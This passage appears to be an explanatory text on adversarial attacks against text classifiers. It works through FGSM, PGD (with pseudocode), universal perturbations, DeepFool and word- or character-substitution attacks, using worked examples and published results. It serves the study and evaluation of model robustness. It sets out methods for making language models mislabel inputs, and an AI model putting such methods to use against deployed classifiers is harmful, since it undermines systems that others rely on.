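The rescaling trick fails for images because the budget applies to the picture, which is the same for every classifier even if a network multiplies pixel values by 10 internally. Pixel values have a fixed range, often written as 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.03 means the same change of brightness for every model. The coordinates in the GloVe table of Gong and colleagues run from about −5.2 to 5.0, but those limits are the extreme values that training produced rather than a fixed range.

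For pixels, the axes are also fixed, since each coordinate is the brightness of one spot. Rotating all embeddings and undoing the rotation in the first layer leaves every prediction and L2 distance the same, but changes L-infinity distances. If the rotation aligns one axis of the small classifier's embedding space with the gradient, the L-infinity distance from "good" to the boundary rises from 0.71 to 1.

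The pixel budget is meant to keep changes to an image too small for a person to notice, and the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) explains that image researchers use these norms to measure this. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) acknowledges that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly. Researchers can at least show people the perturbed image, but they can't do the same check with a perturbed embedding because people don't read embeddings.

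### Choices that papers often leave unstated

The symbol ε can stand for things other than a budget. Gong and colleagues use it for the size of a sign step (0.25 to 0.40), for a factor that scales the gradient in FGM (15 to 100), and for how far DeepFool overshoots the boundary (20 to 50). Their ε values therefore can't be meaningfully compared across the three methods.

The size of a perturbation also depends on whether it includes padding. Gong and colleagues pad short reviews to 400 words but do not say whether their attacks perturb the padding. For a review of 239 words, a sign step of 0.4 has a total length of up to 107 without the padding and 139 with it. Perturbing the padding also lets the attacker change 161 positions that contain no word. Special tokens raise the same issue. BERT puts one at the start of every text, and classifiers built on BERT usually predict the label from that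 position, even though a writer cannot edit the token there.

A method may perturb only part of a long text. Miyato and colleagues perturb up to 400 words from each end of a review, which leaves about 1,700 words unchanged in the middle of the longest review.

Zhu and colleagues say they perturb only the word embeddings, not the position or segment vectors. In a model that sums these vectors, this restricts the attack less than it seems to, because adding r to the word embedding gives the same sum as adding r to the position vector. The choice matters if each kind of vector has its own perturbation budget, or if the budget depends on the vector's length.

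*Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) uses such a relative budget, setting ε = α‖w‖ for each word, where w is the word's embedding and α is a fixed fraction. Li and colleagues found that BERT's embeddings have a mean length of 0.95 for the most frequent words and 1.45 for the rarest group, so a fixed budget of 0.5 would be 53% of the mean length for the first group and 34% for the second. A relative budget removes this difference, and multiplying all the embeddings by 10 also multiplies the budget by 10.

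A budget set as a fraction of an embedding's length can still change when the classifier's predictions don't. If we add (10, 10) to every embedding in the small classifier and change the constant from −2 to −72, all predictions stay the same, and "good" is still 1 away from the boundary. But the length of "good" rises from 1.4 to 15.6, so a budget of half its length rises from 0.7, which is too small to change the label, to 7.8, which is more than enough.

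## One-step and many-step attacks on embeddings: FGSM and PGD

The attacker must find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. Finding it exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation and uses a short formula to find the best perturbation for that approximation. PGD repeats the approximation at a series of points.

### The best step for a linear loss

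Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding e. FGSM uses the same approximation as HotFlip, but for a small perturbation r instead of a swap between tokens:

L(e + r) ≈ L(e) + r · g.

The attacker cannot change L(e), so the aim is to make r · g = r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ as large as possible. Under an L-infinity budget, each coordinate of r can take any value from −ε to ε whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximize each term separately, by choosing +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is FGSM:

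r = ε · sign(g).

The estimated rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under an L2 budget the coordinates share one allowance. The dot product equals ‖r‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when r has the full length ε and points along g. This is FGM:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

with an estimated rise of ε‖g‖₂. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, give the same formula for perturbing BERT's embeddings.

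In the small classifier, both entries of the loss gradient at "good" are negative, so FGSM moves (1, 1) to (1 − ε, 1 − ε) and the margin falls to 5 − 7ε. The label changes once ε exceeds 5/7 (about 0.714), the L-infinity distance to the boundary. At ε = 0.75, the step ends at (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is −0.25. FGM with the same ε ends at (0.55, 0.40), where the margin is 1.25. But the FGSM step has an L2 length of 1.06, and an FGM step of that length would lower the margin to −0.30, slightly lower than FGSM does.

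The margin is linear here, so no other attack with the same budget can beat these two steps. The loss is curved, but with two classes it rises whenever the margin falls, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) similarly notes that one would not expect FGSM to be much weaker than PGD against a linear classifier under an L-infinity budget.

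Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the step from shrinking when the gradient is small. The loss gradient has length 0.033 at "good" and 1.34, about 40 times as much, at a point where the margin is 1. An attack that adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, like Gong and colleagues' version of FGM, takes its smallest steps where the classifier is most confident and the boundary may be furthest away.

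### The same step for a whole text

A text of T tokens has one gradient for each token, and from here on g_i stands for the gradient of token i. FGSM needs no change, since r_i = ε · sign(g_i) for every token. FGM depends on whether the budget covers the whole text or each token:

whole text: r_i = ε · g_i / √(‖g₁‖₂² + … + ‖g_T‖₂²)
each token: r_i = ε · g_i / ‖g_i‖₂

Suppose a text has two tokens whose gradients have lengths 0.4 and 0.3, and ε is 1. With a budget for the whole text, the tokens move by 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.5. With a budget for each token, both move by 1 and the estimate is 0.7. In FGSM, too, the distance a token moves doesn't depend on the length of its gradient, so a token that barely affects the label moves as far as the word that decides it, provided neither gradient has a zero coordinate.

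FGSM works on any vector with a gradient, including one that represents an entire text. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) applied an FGSM step of 0.05 to the output of a separate encoder, then used a decoder to generate a new text from the perturbed vector. They attacked a news classifier with four topics and 90% accuracy. The success rate ranged from 15% for world news to 33% for science and technology. However, the decoder changed the texts substantially even without an attack. It turned a report on Olympic cycling medals into one about Indian cricket, so a small step in this space does not keep the new text close to the original.

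### Projected gradient descent

One way to improve on FGSM is to take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang trace PGD to this idea, known as the basic iterative method. PGD added random starting points. The algorithm for text, with an L2 budget for each token, is as follows.

```
Input: embeddings e_1 ... e_T, correct label y,
       budget ε, step size α, K steps, R random starts

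For each start:
    for every token i that may move:
        draw a random r_i with length at most ε
    for padding and special tokens:
        set r_i = 0 and keep it there
    Repeat K times:
        run the classifier on e_1 + r_1, ..., e_T + r_T
        compute g_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to r_i
        for every token i that may move:
            r_i = r_i + α · g_i / ‖g_i‖₂
            if ‖r_i‖₂ > ε:  r_i = ε · r_i / ‖r_i‖₂
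        if the label at the new point is not y:
            stop and report success

If no start succeeds, count the text as robust to this attack.
```

The gradient with respect to r_i is taken at the perturbed point e_i + r_i, so it changes from round to round. If it is exactly zero, the program skips that token's step. The second line of the update is the projection, which shortens any perturbation that has left the allowed ball without changing its direction.

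For a whole-text budget, the attacker joins all the r_i into one long vector, does the same with the g_i, and uses the lengths of the joined vectors in both lines. In the L-infinity version, the step is α · sign(g_i), and the projection clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) gives this version for images, with each coordinate of the starting perturbation drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

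*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) runs ten PGD steps on GPT-2's token embeddings, after the lookup and before the model adds the position vectors. Special tokens stay fixed, and the perturbation to each other token stays within its own L2 ball. The radius is 5% to 10% of the mean embedding norm in the current batch.

The random start is easy to get wrong in high dimensions. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang draw every coordinate uniformly between −ε and ε and divide the result by √L, where L is the length of the text. They note that this start may fall outside their whole-text budget. If L counts tokens, it nearly always does. BERT has 768 coordinates per token, so the start's length is about ε × √(768/3), or 16ε. The first projection then shrinks it to a nearly random point on the surface of the ball, leaving almost nothing of the first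 gradient step. Dividing by the square root of the total number of coordinates would give a start of about 0.58ε. With 20 steps, their attack can recover from a poor start, but an attack with two or three steps might not.

### A margin where the second step helps

Repeating the step gains nothing in the small classifier, because its gradient points the same way everywhere. Take instead a classifier with the curved margin

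f(x) = x₁ · x₂ − 0.197,

an input at (1, 0.5) and an L2 budget of 0.3. The margin starts at 0.303. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (0.5, 1) at the input and has length 1.118. The linear approximation predicts that a full step against the gradient will bring the margin to 0.303 − 0.3 × 1.118 = −0.032, which would change the label.

| Stage | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5) | 0.303 |
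| After one full step | (0.866, 0.232) | 0.004 |
| After a second full step, before projection | (0.788, −0.058) | −0.243 |
| After projection | (0.894, 0.220) | −0.001 |
| Best point within the budget | (0.935, 0.207) | −0.003 |

The actual margin after one step is still slightly positive, so FGM fails. At the new point the gradient is (0.232, 0.866), so x₂ now matters 3.7 times as much as x₁, up from twice as much. The second step therefore points more towards lowering x₂. It lengthens the perturbation to 0.60, and the projection shortens it to the budget of 0.3. The perturbation is then as long as it was after the first step but points in a better direction, and the label changes. Further steps would bring the margin close to −0.003. The gain over one step is tiny in this example, and it changes the label only because the constant 0.197 places the boundary between the one-step and two-step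 results. In a deep network the gradient's direction can change much more within the budget.

### Step size, restarts and cost

The size of the steps matters as well as their number. In the curved example, two steps of 0.15 leave the margin at 0.002 and fail, while two steps of 0.3 succeed. Two steps of 0.15 reach the edge of the ball only if they go in a straight line, so the attacker has no length left to correct the direction of the first step.

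A step size of ε/K always has this drawback when the attack starts from zero. The lengths of the K steps add up to ε, so the perturbation never leaves the ball and the projection never changes it. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines PGD this way. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang instead take 20 steps of 0.2ε, which add up to 4ε. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) attacks images with 100 steps that add up to 2.5ε. If the steps are too large, the perturbation may jump back and forth across the best point.

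Random restarts help when the gradient at the input is zero. Suppose the margin is x₁ · x₂ + 0.05 and the input is (0, 0). The gradient there is (0, 0), so FGSM, FGM and PGD without a random start all leave the input unchanged. Yet a budget of 0.4 is enough to reach (0.28, −0.28), where the margin is about −0.03. From almost any random start, gradient steps lead to this point or its mirror image. Restarts can also help when the gradient is not zero, because different starts can lead to different local maxima of the loss, and the attacker needs only one that changes the label.

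Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so an attack with K steps and R starts takes about K·R times as much computation as FGSM. The attack on vision-language models uses five starts of 100 steps, or up to 500 passes in each direction per image, and runs once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the margin. Many inputs need far fewer passes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which a 20-step attack first succeeds. A model with ordinary training mostly failed after the first update. For a model trained on perturbed inputs, some samples failed early and others only after many steps, so stopping the attack after five steps would have made the late failures look robust.

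### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

If PGD changes the label, the classifier is vulnerable at that budget, but if PGD fails, a successful perturbation may still exist. Accuracy after an attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

On images, the choice between FGSM and PGD alone can move this bound a long way. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares the two on a classifier of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 95.03% under FGSM and 93.90% under 20-step PGD. At 0.10 the figures were 84.62% and 75.14%. PGD brought accuracy down to 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. The difference is negligible at small budgets, where the linear approximation is good, and grows as the steps become longer. (The paper also tests a text classifier, but with preset edits rather than gradients.)

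The gap can be far wider if the model hides its gradient, which Wiyatno and colleagues call gradient masking. They report that several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on it and that researchers soon circumvented them. Training on FGSM perturbations can also cause masking. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), classifiers trained this way resist FGSM but remain vulnerable to iterative attacks. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the loss becomes sharply curved around the training points, so the gradient at the input no longer indicates which direction an attack should take. FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did early in training, but much less once masking set in.

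Masking can occur without special training. If we multiply both of the small classifier's scores by 100, every label and every word's distance to the boundary stay the same. But the margin of "good" is now 500, and the loss gradient contains the factor exp(−500), which rounds to zero in single precision. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not move the embedding, and the classifier appears robust at any budget. The gradient of the margin is (300, 400), without that factor, and following it restores the original attack. This is a good reason to run PGD on the margin as well as on the loss.

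Randomness in the classifier can also weaken an attack. If the classifier switches off units at random, each gradient is noisy, and a one-step attack may move the embeddings in the wrong direction. The classifier that Lei and colleagues attacked had this kind of randomness. Averaging the gradient over several runs reduces the noise.

*Fortified Networks* (2018) lists checks that can expose a weak attack on an image classifier, and they carry over to embeddings fairly well:

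- PGD with an unlimited budget and many steps should always succeed. On embeddings the reason is especially clear, because a large enough budget includes the embeddings of every other text of the same length, and some of those have a different label.
- Many small steps should do better than one large step. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a very large gap between the two suggests that the gradient at the input is not useful. A linear classifier is an exception to the original check, since there the two attacks tie.
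- An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that does not. If a word swap changes the label, and the new embedding lies within the budget, then PGD should also find a perturbation that changes it.

### A language model under several embedding attacks

Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on six tasks in sequence: detecting anger in tweets, classifying emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, writing summaries, and writing headlines. Each task had 200 test texts. They used PGD with five and with ten steps and a random perturbation, all with an L2 budget of 0.1, and FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.0005. They also tested edits to 5% or 10% of the words.

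After ordinary sequential training, the mean score over the six tasks was 55.21 on unaltered texts and 37.47 on average over the five attacks. With a different task order, it was 53.15 on unaltered texts and 32.34 under PGD. The score under PGD fell steadily as the budget grew. These mean scores combine classification accuracy with overlap with a reference text, which is the measure used for summaries and headlines. Averaging over the five attacks hides how much stronger PGD was than FGSM.

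Even with separate scores, FGSM and PGD could not be compared fairly, because their budgets differ. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates per token, so an FGSM step of 0.0005 has an L2 length of about 0.028 per token. For texts of more than 13 tokens, the step across the whole text exceeds PGD's L2 limit of 0.1. A fair comparison would run PGD under the same L-infinity limit as FGSM.

The PGD figures may also understate the model's weakness. Liu and colleagues chose a step size that leaves no room for correction. They also report that a single PGD step with a budget of 0.1 had a mean length of only 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the task, although a normalized full step should have a length of exactly 0.1. At this size, the token nearest to each perturbed embedding was always the original one, so replacing each embedding with that token would have restored the original text.

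### One perturbation for every text

PGD normally searches for a new perturbation for each text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, instead looked for a single vector δ that they could add to every token of every text. They maximized the average loss over N training texts:

maximize (1/N) · Σ L(e_1 + δ, …, e_T + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The search resembles PGD. It starts with δ = 0, computes the gradient for a batch of 32 texts, takes a step and projects δ back into the ball. Since δ shifts all tokens at once, its gradient for one text is the sum of that text's token gradients. The normalized step in the printed algorithm has a minus sign, which would lower the loss, but given the results this is presumably a misprint. After the search, the attack needs no further gradients, and the same δ works on texts not used in it.

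Gao and Oates tested BERT on four tasks, including SST-2 (deciding whether a sentence from a film review is favourable) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). They compared δ with a random vector of the same length and with a separate trained vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table gives accuracy on texts not used in the search.

| Budget per token | SST-2, random vector | SST-2, one trained vector | SST-2, trained vector for each vocabulary token | QNLI, one trained vector |
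|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.10 | 92.9% | 82.3% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| 0.15 | 93.0% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.20 | 93.1% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 49.9% |

The random vector did no harm at any budget, so the classifier tolerates shifts of this size in most directions, though not in the direction of the trained vector. At a budget of 0.20, the trained vector's length is roughly 14% to 21% of the mean lengths that Li and colleagues measured for BERT's embeddings.

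Accuracy on QNLI may have fallen to about 50% because the same vector δ was added to every token. In a linear classifier that averages its embeddings, this shifts every text's average by δ. A shift that makes favourable reviews look unfavourable, for example, also makes unfavourable reviews look more unfavourable. Such a shift can push every text into one class, which gives 50% accuracy if the classes are equally common, but it cannot reverse both labels. BERT is not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation.

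To show that δ is hard to notice, Gao and Oates report that tokens mostly kept their five nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 83.5% on SST-2 at the largest budget. This is weak evidence. Their figures for random vectors suggest that they compared the shifted embeddings with one another, and in that case a high overlap is partly automatic. Adding the same vector to every embedding can change the cosine similarities between them but not the distances.

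The attack in the vocabulary column uses a separate vector for each token. These vectors could all be equal, so on the texts used in the search, the best set must do at least as well as the best shared vector. But on held-out SST-2 texts the separate vectors did worse at every budget, and on QNLI at a budget of 0.20 they left accuracy at 90.8%, compared with 49.9% for the shared vector. Overfitting may explain some of this, but a likely cause is that rare tokens appear in few batches, so their vectors hardly train.

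The shared vector could also have been stronger. In a further test on SST-2, at a budget of 0.15, Gao and Oates used a simpler optimizer with unnormalized gradients and only part of the training texts. Accuracy fell to between 58.8% and 66.3%, compared with 70.4% in the main experiment. With just 10% of the texts, it fell to 66.3%.

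## The smallest perturbation that changes the label: DeepFool

FGSM and PGD start from a budget and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. DeepFool needs no budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, ask instead how short a perturbation can be and still change the label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

DeepFool produces a distance for each input. If this were exactly the smallest L2 distance that changes the label, we would know whether an attack could succeed at any given L2 budget, because the budget must be at least that large.

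### The nearest point on a straight boundary

Suppose that the margin is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, and positive at x. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when f(x) + w · r = 0. As with FGM, the margin changes fastest along its gradient, so r can be shortest when it points exactly against w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length f(x) / ‖w‖₂.

For "good" in the small classifier, r = −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This perturbation has length 1 and moves the embedding to (0.4, 0.2), as before.

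The sign step of 5/7 that reaches the same boundary has an L2 length of 1.01. The two lengths are this close only because the weights 3 and 4 are nearly equal. With weights of 4.9 and 1 and the same margin, the shortest perturbation would still have a length of about 1, but the sign step would have a length of 1.20.

For the L-infinity norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive

r = −f(x) · sign(w) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

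which in the example is exactly the sign step of 5/7. This version of DeepFool is an FGSM step on the margin, with a size that follows from the margin instead of being the attacker's choice.

Multiplying the classifier's scores by 100 made FGSM on the loss fail, but it doesn't change DeepFool's result, because DeepFool computes its steps from the margin rather than the loss.

### Curved boundaries, several classes and the overshoot

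When the margin is curved, DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats:

x_next = x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The table shows it applied to the curved margin used for PGD, f(x) = x₁ · x₂ − 0.197, starting at (1, 0.5).

| Stage | Point | Margin | L2 distance from the input |
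|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5) | 0.303 | 0 |
| After one step | (0.879, 0.258) | 0.029 | 0.271 |
| After two steps | (0.870, 0.227) | 0.0003 | 0.303 |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.935, 0.211) | 0 | 0.297 |

Two steps bring the margin almost to zero. On image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three.

The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, as they do here. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1 + η, with an overshoot η of 0.02. For "good" this gives (−0.612, −0.816), which moves the embedding to (0.388, 0.184), where the margin is −0.1. Gong and colleagues use an overshoot of 20 to 50 on word embeddings, which carries the result far past the boundary.

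With more than two classes, there is a boundary for each rival class. DeepFool divides the margin over each rival by the length of that margin's gradient and steps towards the class with the smallest result, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the small classifier had a third class, "mixed", which trailed "favourable" by only 2, and the gradient of this margin had length 1. "Mixed" would have the second-highest score, but its boundary would be 2 away, while that of "unfavourable" is 1 away. DeepFool needs a gradient for every class at every step, so it takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

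For a whole text, DeepFool can treat all the embeddings as one long vector. Each token's embedding then moves in proportion to its own gradient, as in FGM with a whole-text budget, but DeepFool doesn't need a preset budget.

### Average distance as a robustness score

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn these distances into a score for a whole classifier. They divide the length of each perturbation by the length of the input and average over N test inputs:

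score = (1/N) · Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

A higher score means a more robust classifier. The relative distance for "good" is 1/1.41, or 0.71. GoogLeNet scored 0.0019, so a perturbation with about 0.2% of the image's length was enough, on average, to change the label.

The DeepFool paper also calculated the score with FGSM perturbations, using the smallest step that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as long as DeepFool's. Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm, since a sign step minimizes the largest coordinate change, not the L2 length. With L-infinity lengths, the ratio fell to between 1.9 and 3.0. FGSM also had to use one step size for all images, so it moved easily misclassified images further than necessary.

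Dividing the distance to the boundary by the input's norm removes the effect of rescaling the embeddings, as it does for relative budgets. It also makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, at least in a classifier that averages its embeddings, because both the distance and the norm tend to grow with the square root of the number of tokens. But shifting every embedding in the small classifier by (10, 10), which also distorted relative budgets, lowers the relative distance of "good" from 0.71 to 0.06.

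The score doesn't measure whether the classifier's original labels were right. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that if the classifier has already mislabelled an input, moving it to the nearest boundary may correct the error. The score should therefore cover only texts the classifier labels correctly, or at least appear next to its accuracy.

Accuracy can also improve while the distance to the decision boundary shrinks. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track this distance while training image classifiers. After the first pass through the training data, the average distance tended to fall, even while the error on test images was still falling.

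### Why the distance is an upper estimate

If DeepFool changes the label, the smallest perturbation that does so may be shorter than the one DeepFool found, but it can't be longer. In the curved example, DeepFool's perturbation has length 0.303, but the nearest boundary point is 0.297 away. Anyone who took 0.303 as the minimum would conclude that a budget of 0.3 was safe, although PGD changed the label with that budget.

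The error arises because each step is the shortest one from the current point, not from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Mickisch and colleagues likewise treat its result as an upper bound, because computing the exact distance is generally intractable for a deep network. Proving that no smaller perturbation changes the label requires a method that bounds the scores over a whole region.

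*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) examined this error on image classifiers and found two faults in DeepFool's perturbations. They often went past the boundary, so they still worked after being shortened by almost a tenth. They also pointed in the wrong direction. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its cosine similarity with the margin's gradient there should be 1 or −1, depending on the sign convention. Ignoring the sign, DeepFool's average was 0.89 for a small network but only 0.14 for the deeper ResNet-18.

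Their remedy is to project the perturbation onto the gradient n at the point DeepFool has reached:

r_new = (r · n) · n / ‖n‖₂².

In the curved example, this shortens the perturbation from 0.3029 to 0.2975, close to the true minimum of 0.2965, and moves the perturbed input just across the boundary. On real networks, the new method alternates DeepFool runs with these projections until the label changes.

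| Image classifier | Median length, DeepFool | Median length, SuperDeepFool | Gradients per image, DeepFool | Gradients per image, SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 | 37 |

DeepFool's typical distance was thus about three times too long, and the newer figures are also only upper estimates. An error this large matters when comparing models, because if DeepFool overestimates the distance more on one network than on another, the first can get the higher robustness score without being more robust. The distances that Mickisch and colleagues tracked during training have the same weakness, since the error may have changed as the network did.

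DeepFool can also fail where the gradient is zero, because its formula then divides by zero. When Mickisch and colleagues found no adversarial example for an image, they added random noise and tried again, much like a random restart in PGD.

### Using DeepFool to choose synonyms

DeepFool's perturbed embeddings are no more likely than PGD's to be real words. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) avoids this problem by using DeepFool only to find a direction. It divides the classifier into an encoder, which turns a text into a single vector v, and a final part that computes the scores from v. It then attacks the final part with DeepFool and uses the resulting direction to choose among synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning.

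The attack repeats these steps:

1. For every word not yet tried, replace it with an unknown word whose embedding is all zeros, and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls. Select the word with the largest fall.
2. Look up the selected word's synonyms in WordNet.
3. Compute the sentence vector v of the current text, and use DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point b. The vector r = b − v points towards the boundary.
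4. Put each synonym into the text, compute the new sentence vector v′, and measure how far it has moved towards the boundary: (v′ − v) · r / ‖r‖₂.
5. Keep the synonym with the largest value, or the original word if every value is negative.
6. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go on to the next word, up to 50 replacements for a film review or 25 for a news item.

The attack feeds the classifier only candidate texts that somebody could type, never b itself, so it doesn't have to turn anything back into words at the end.

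Suppose the sentence vector in the small classifier is the embedding of the third word. The direction from "good" to the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8). Replacing "good" with "decent" moves the vector by (0.5, −0.6), and the dot product of this move with that direction is −0.3 + 0.48 = 0.18. The distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.82, so the attack would need further replacements elsewhere in the review.

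In one of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples, the attack replaced three words in a negative review of a dinosaur film: "boredom" with "ennui", "save" with "preserve" and "unfortunately" with "regrettably". The review's distance to the decision boundary went from 0.80 to 0.56, then 0.25, then −0.14, where the minus sign means that the review had crossed the boundary. The probability of "negative" fell from 84% to 43%.

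These numbers also suggest that DeepFool contributed little to the attack. Meng and Wattenhofer mention only one fully connected layer after the encoder. If that was the only one, the boundary is flat in the space of sentence vectors, and with two classes the synonym that moves the vector furthest towards the boundary also reduces the margin most. In the dinosaur review, the margin implied by the probabilities is 2.0 to 2.1 times the distance at every stage, as expected from a flat boundary. The attack already computes a sentence vector for every synonym, so it could have found the same synonym by computing the probabilities and choosing the one that made the original label least likely. With four classes of news the direction could matter more, because DeepFool also selects the nearest rival class.

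### Results on film reviews and news

Meng and Wattenhofer attacked convolutional (CNN) and recurrent (LSTM) networks. They used IMDB film reviews, which average 258 words, and AG's News items, which average 43. For comparison, they ran PWWS, a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues. It also replaces words with WordNet synonyms, but ranks the options by their importance to the prediction and by how much they lower the correct class's probability.

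| Texts and network | Success, PWWS | Words replaced, PWWS | Success, Meng and Wattenhofer | Words replaced, Meng and Wattenhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.95% | 3.59% | 96.12% | 3.19% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.09% | 3.79% | 99.09% | 2.97% |
| AG's News, CNN | 85.95% | 10.01% | 86.49% | 16.33% |
| AG's News, recurrent | 79.90% | 15.33% | 87.08% | 14.91% |

The new attack did clearly better on film reviews. On the CNN for news, it succeeded about as often as PWWS but replaced many more words. PWWS was slow, so its figures come from 1,000 random texts per dataset, while the new attack ran on the full test sets. Chance alone can't explain a 15-point gap in a sample that size. But if DeepFool's direction was only another way of measuring the margin, the gain on film reviews probably comes from something else, perhaps re-ranking the words after each replacement.

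The attack changes a far larger share of the words in news items than in film reviews, mostly because news items are shorter. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly eight changed words per film review and six or seven per news item.

Meng and Wattenhofer also showed each of 100 original and 100 altered texts per dataset to five crowd workers. By majority vote, the workers labelled 92% of the original reviews and 90% of the altered ones correctly. For news, accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, so some of the successful attacks probably obscured the topic for people too. The workers rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals at 3.40 for reviews and 3.29 for news, on a scale from 1 to 5.

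The similarity ratings are hard to interpret, because the workers gave only 4.13 to pairs of identical film reviews. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), who include Wattenhofer, argue that people comparing two long documents do not look closely at a few changed words, so they highlighted single replacements in short fragments. Only 13% of the replacements made by PWWS scored above "Somewhat Agree" on whether the meaning stayed the same. They did not test the geometry-inspired attack, but it takes its synonyms from the same dictionary as PWWS. A change of meaning need not change the correct label, though. When the geometry-inspired attack replaced "killer" with "slayer" in a report on an execution in Japan, the classifier changed its label from world news to sports, although readers would still call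 it world news.

### Later attacks that try to change little

The 2020 results concern small networks with fixed word embeddings. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) adapted the attack to BERT and replaced DeepFool's direction with the gradient of the loss at the sentence vector. The two directions are identical when there are two classes and the boundary is flat. BERT now generated the replacements, and a filter removed words with dissimilar counter-fitted embeddings. On IMDB the attack succeeded on 98.7% of texts and replaced 3.5% of the words, compared with 99.2% and 4.3% for PWWS, so it no longer led in success rate. On AG's News it still led, with 86.2% against 63.6%, but this may be because the replacements came from a different source.

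Changing a single word is often enough to change the label. *Single Word Change is All You Need* first identifies 50 words that are especially good at changing a classifier's labels, then tries them at every position in a text. Against BERT, one replacement succeeded on 82.7% of AG's News items and 93.5% of short film reviews. Human judges said that 87% and 93% of the altered texts kept their original label.

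For one-word changes, an exhaustive search can also show for certain whether any replacement changes the label, which DeepFool cannot do for embeddings. In the same paper, this search covered the whole vocabulary and took about 12 minutes per news item and 7 per film review. It did not consider whether the new text made sense.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the number of changes grows. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) count each single-character insertion, deletion or replacement as one edit. By their formula, an alphabet of 100 characters allows more than 100 million texts within four edits of any given text. Their attack, Charmer, therefore makes one edit at a time. It tests which positions matter most, tries every character there, and keeps the edit that lowers the margin most. On AG's News,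 it fooled BERT on 98.51% of texts with an average of 3.68 edits. Like DeepFool, it is greedy, so it might sometimes use more edits than necessary.

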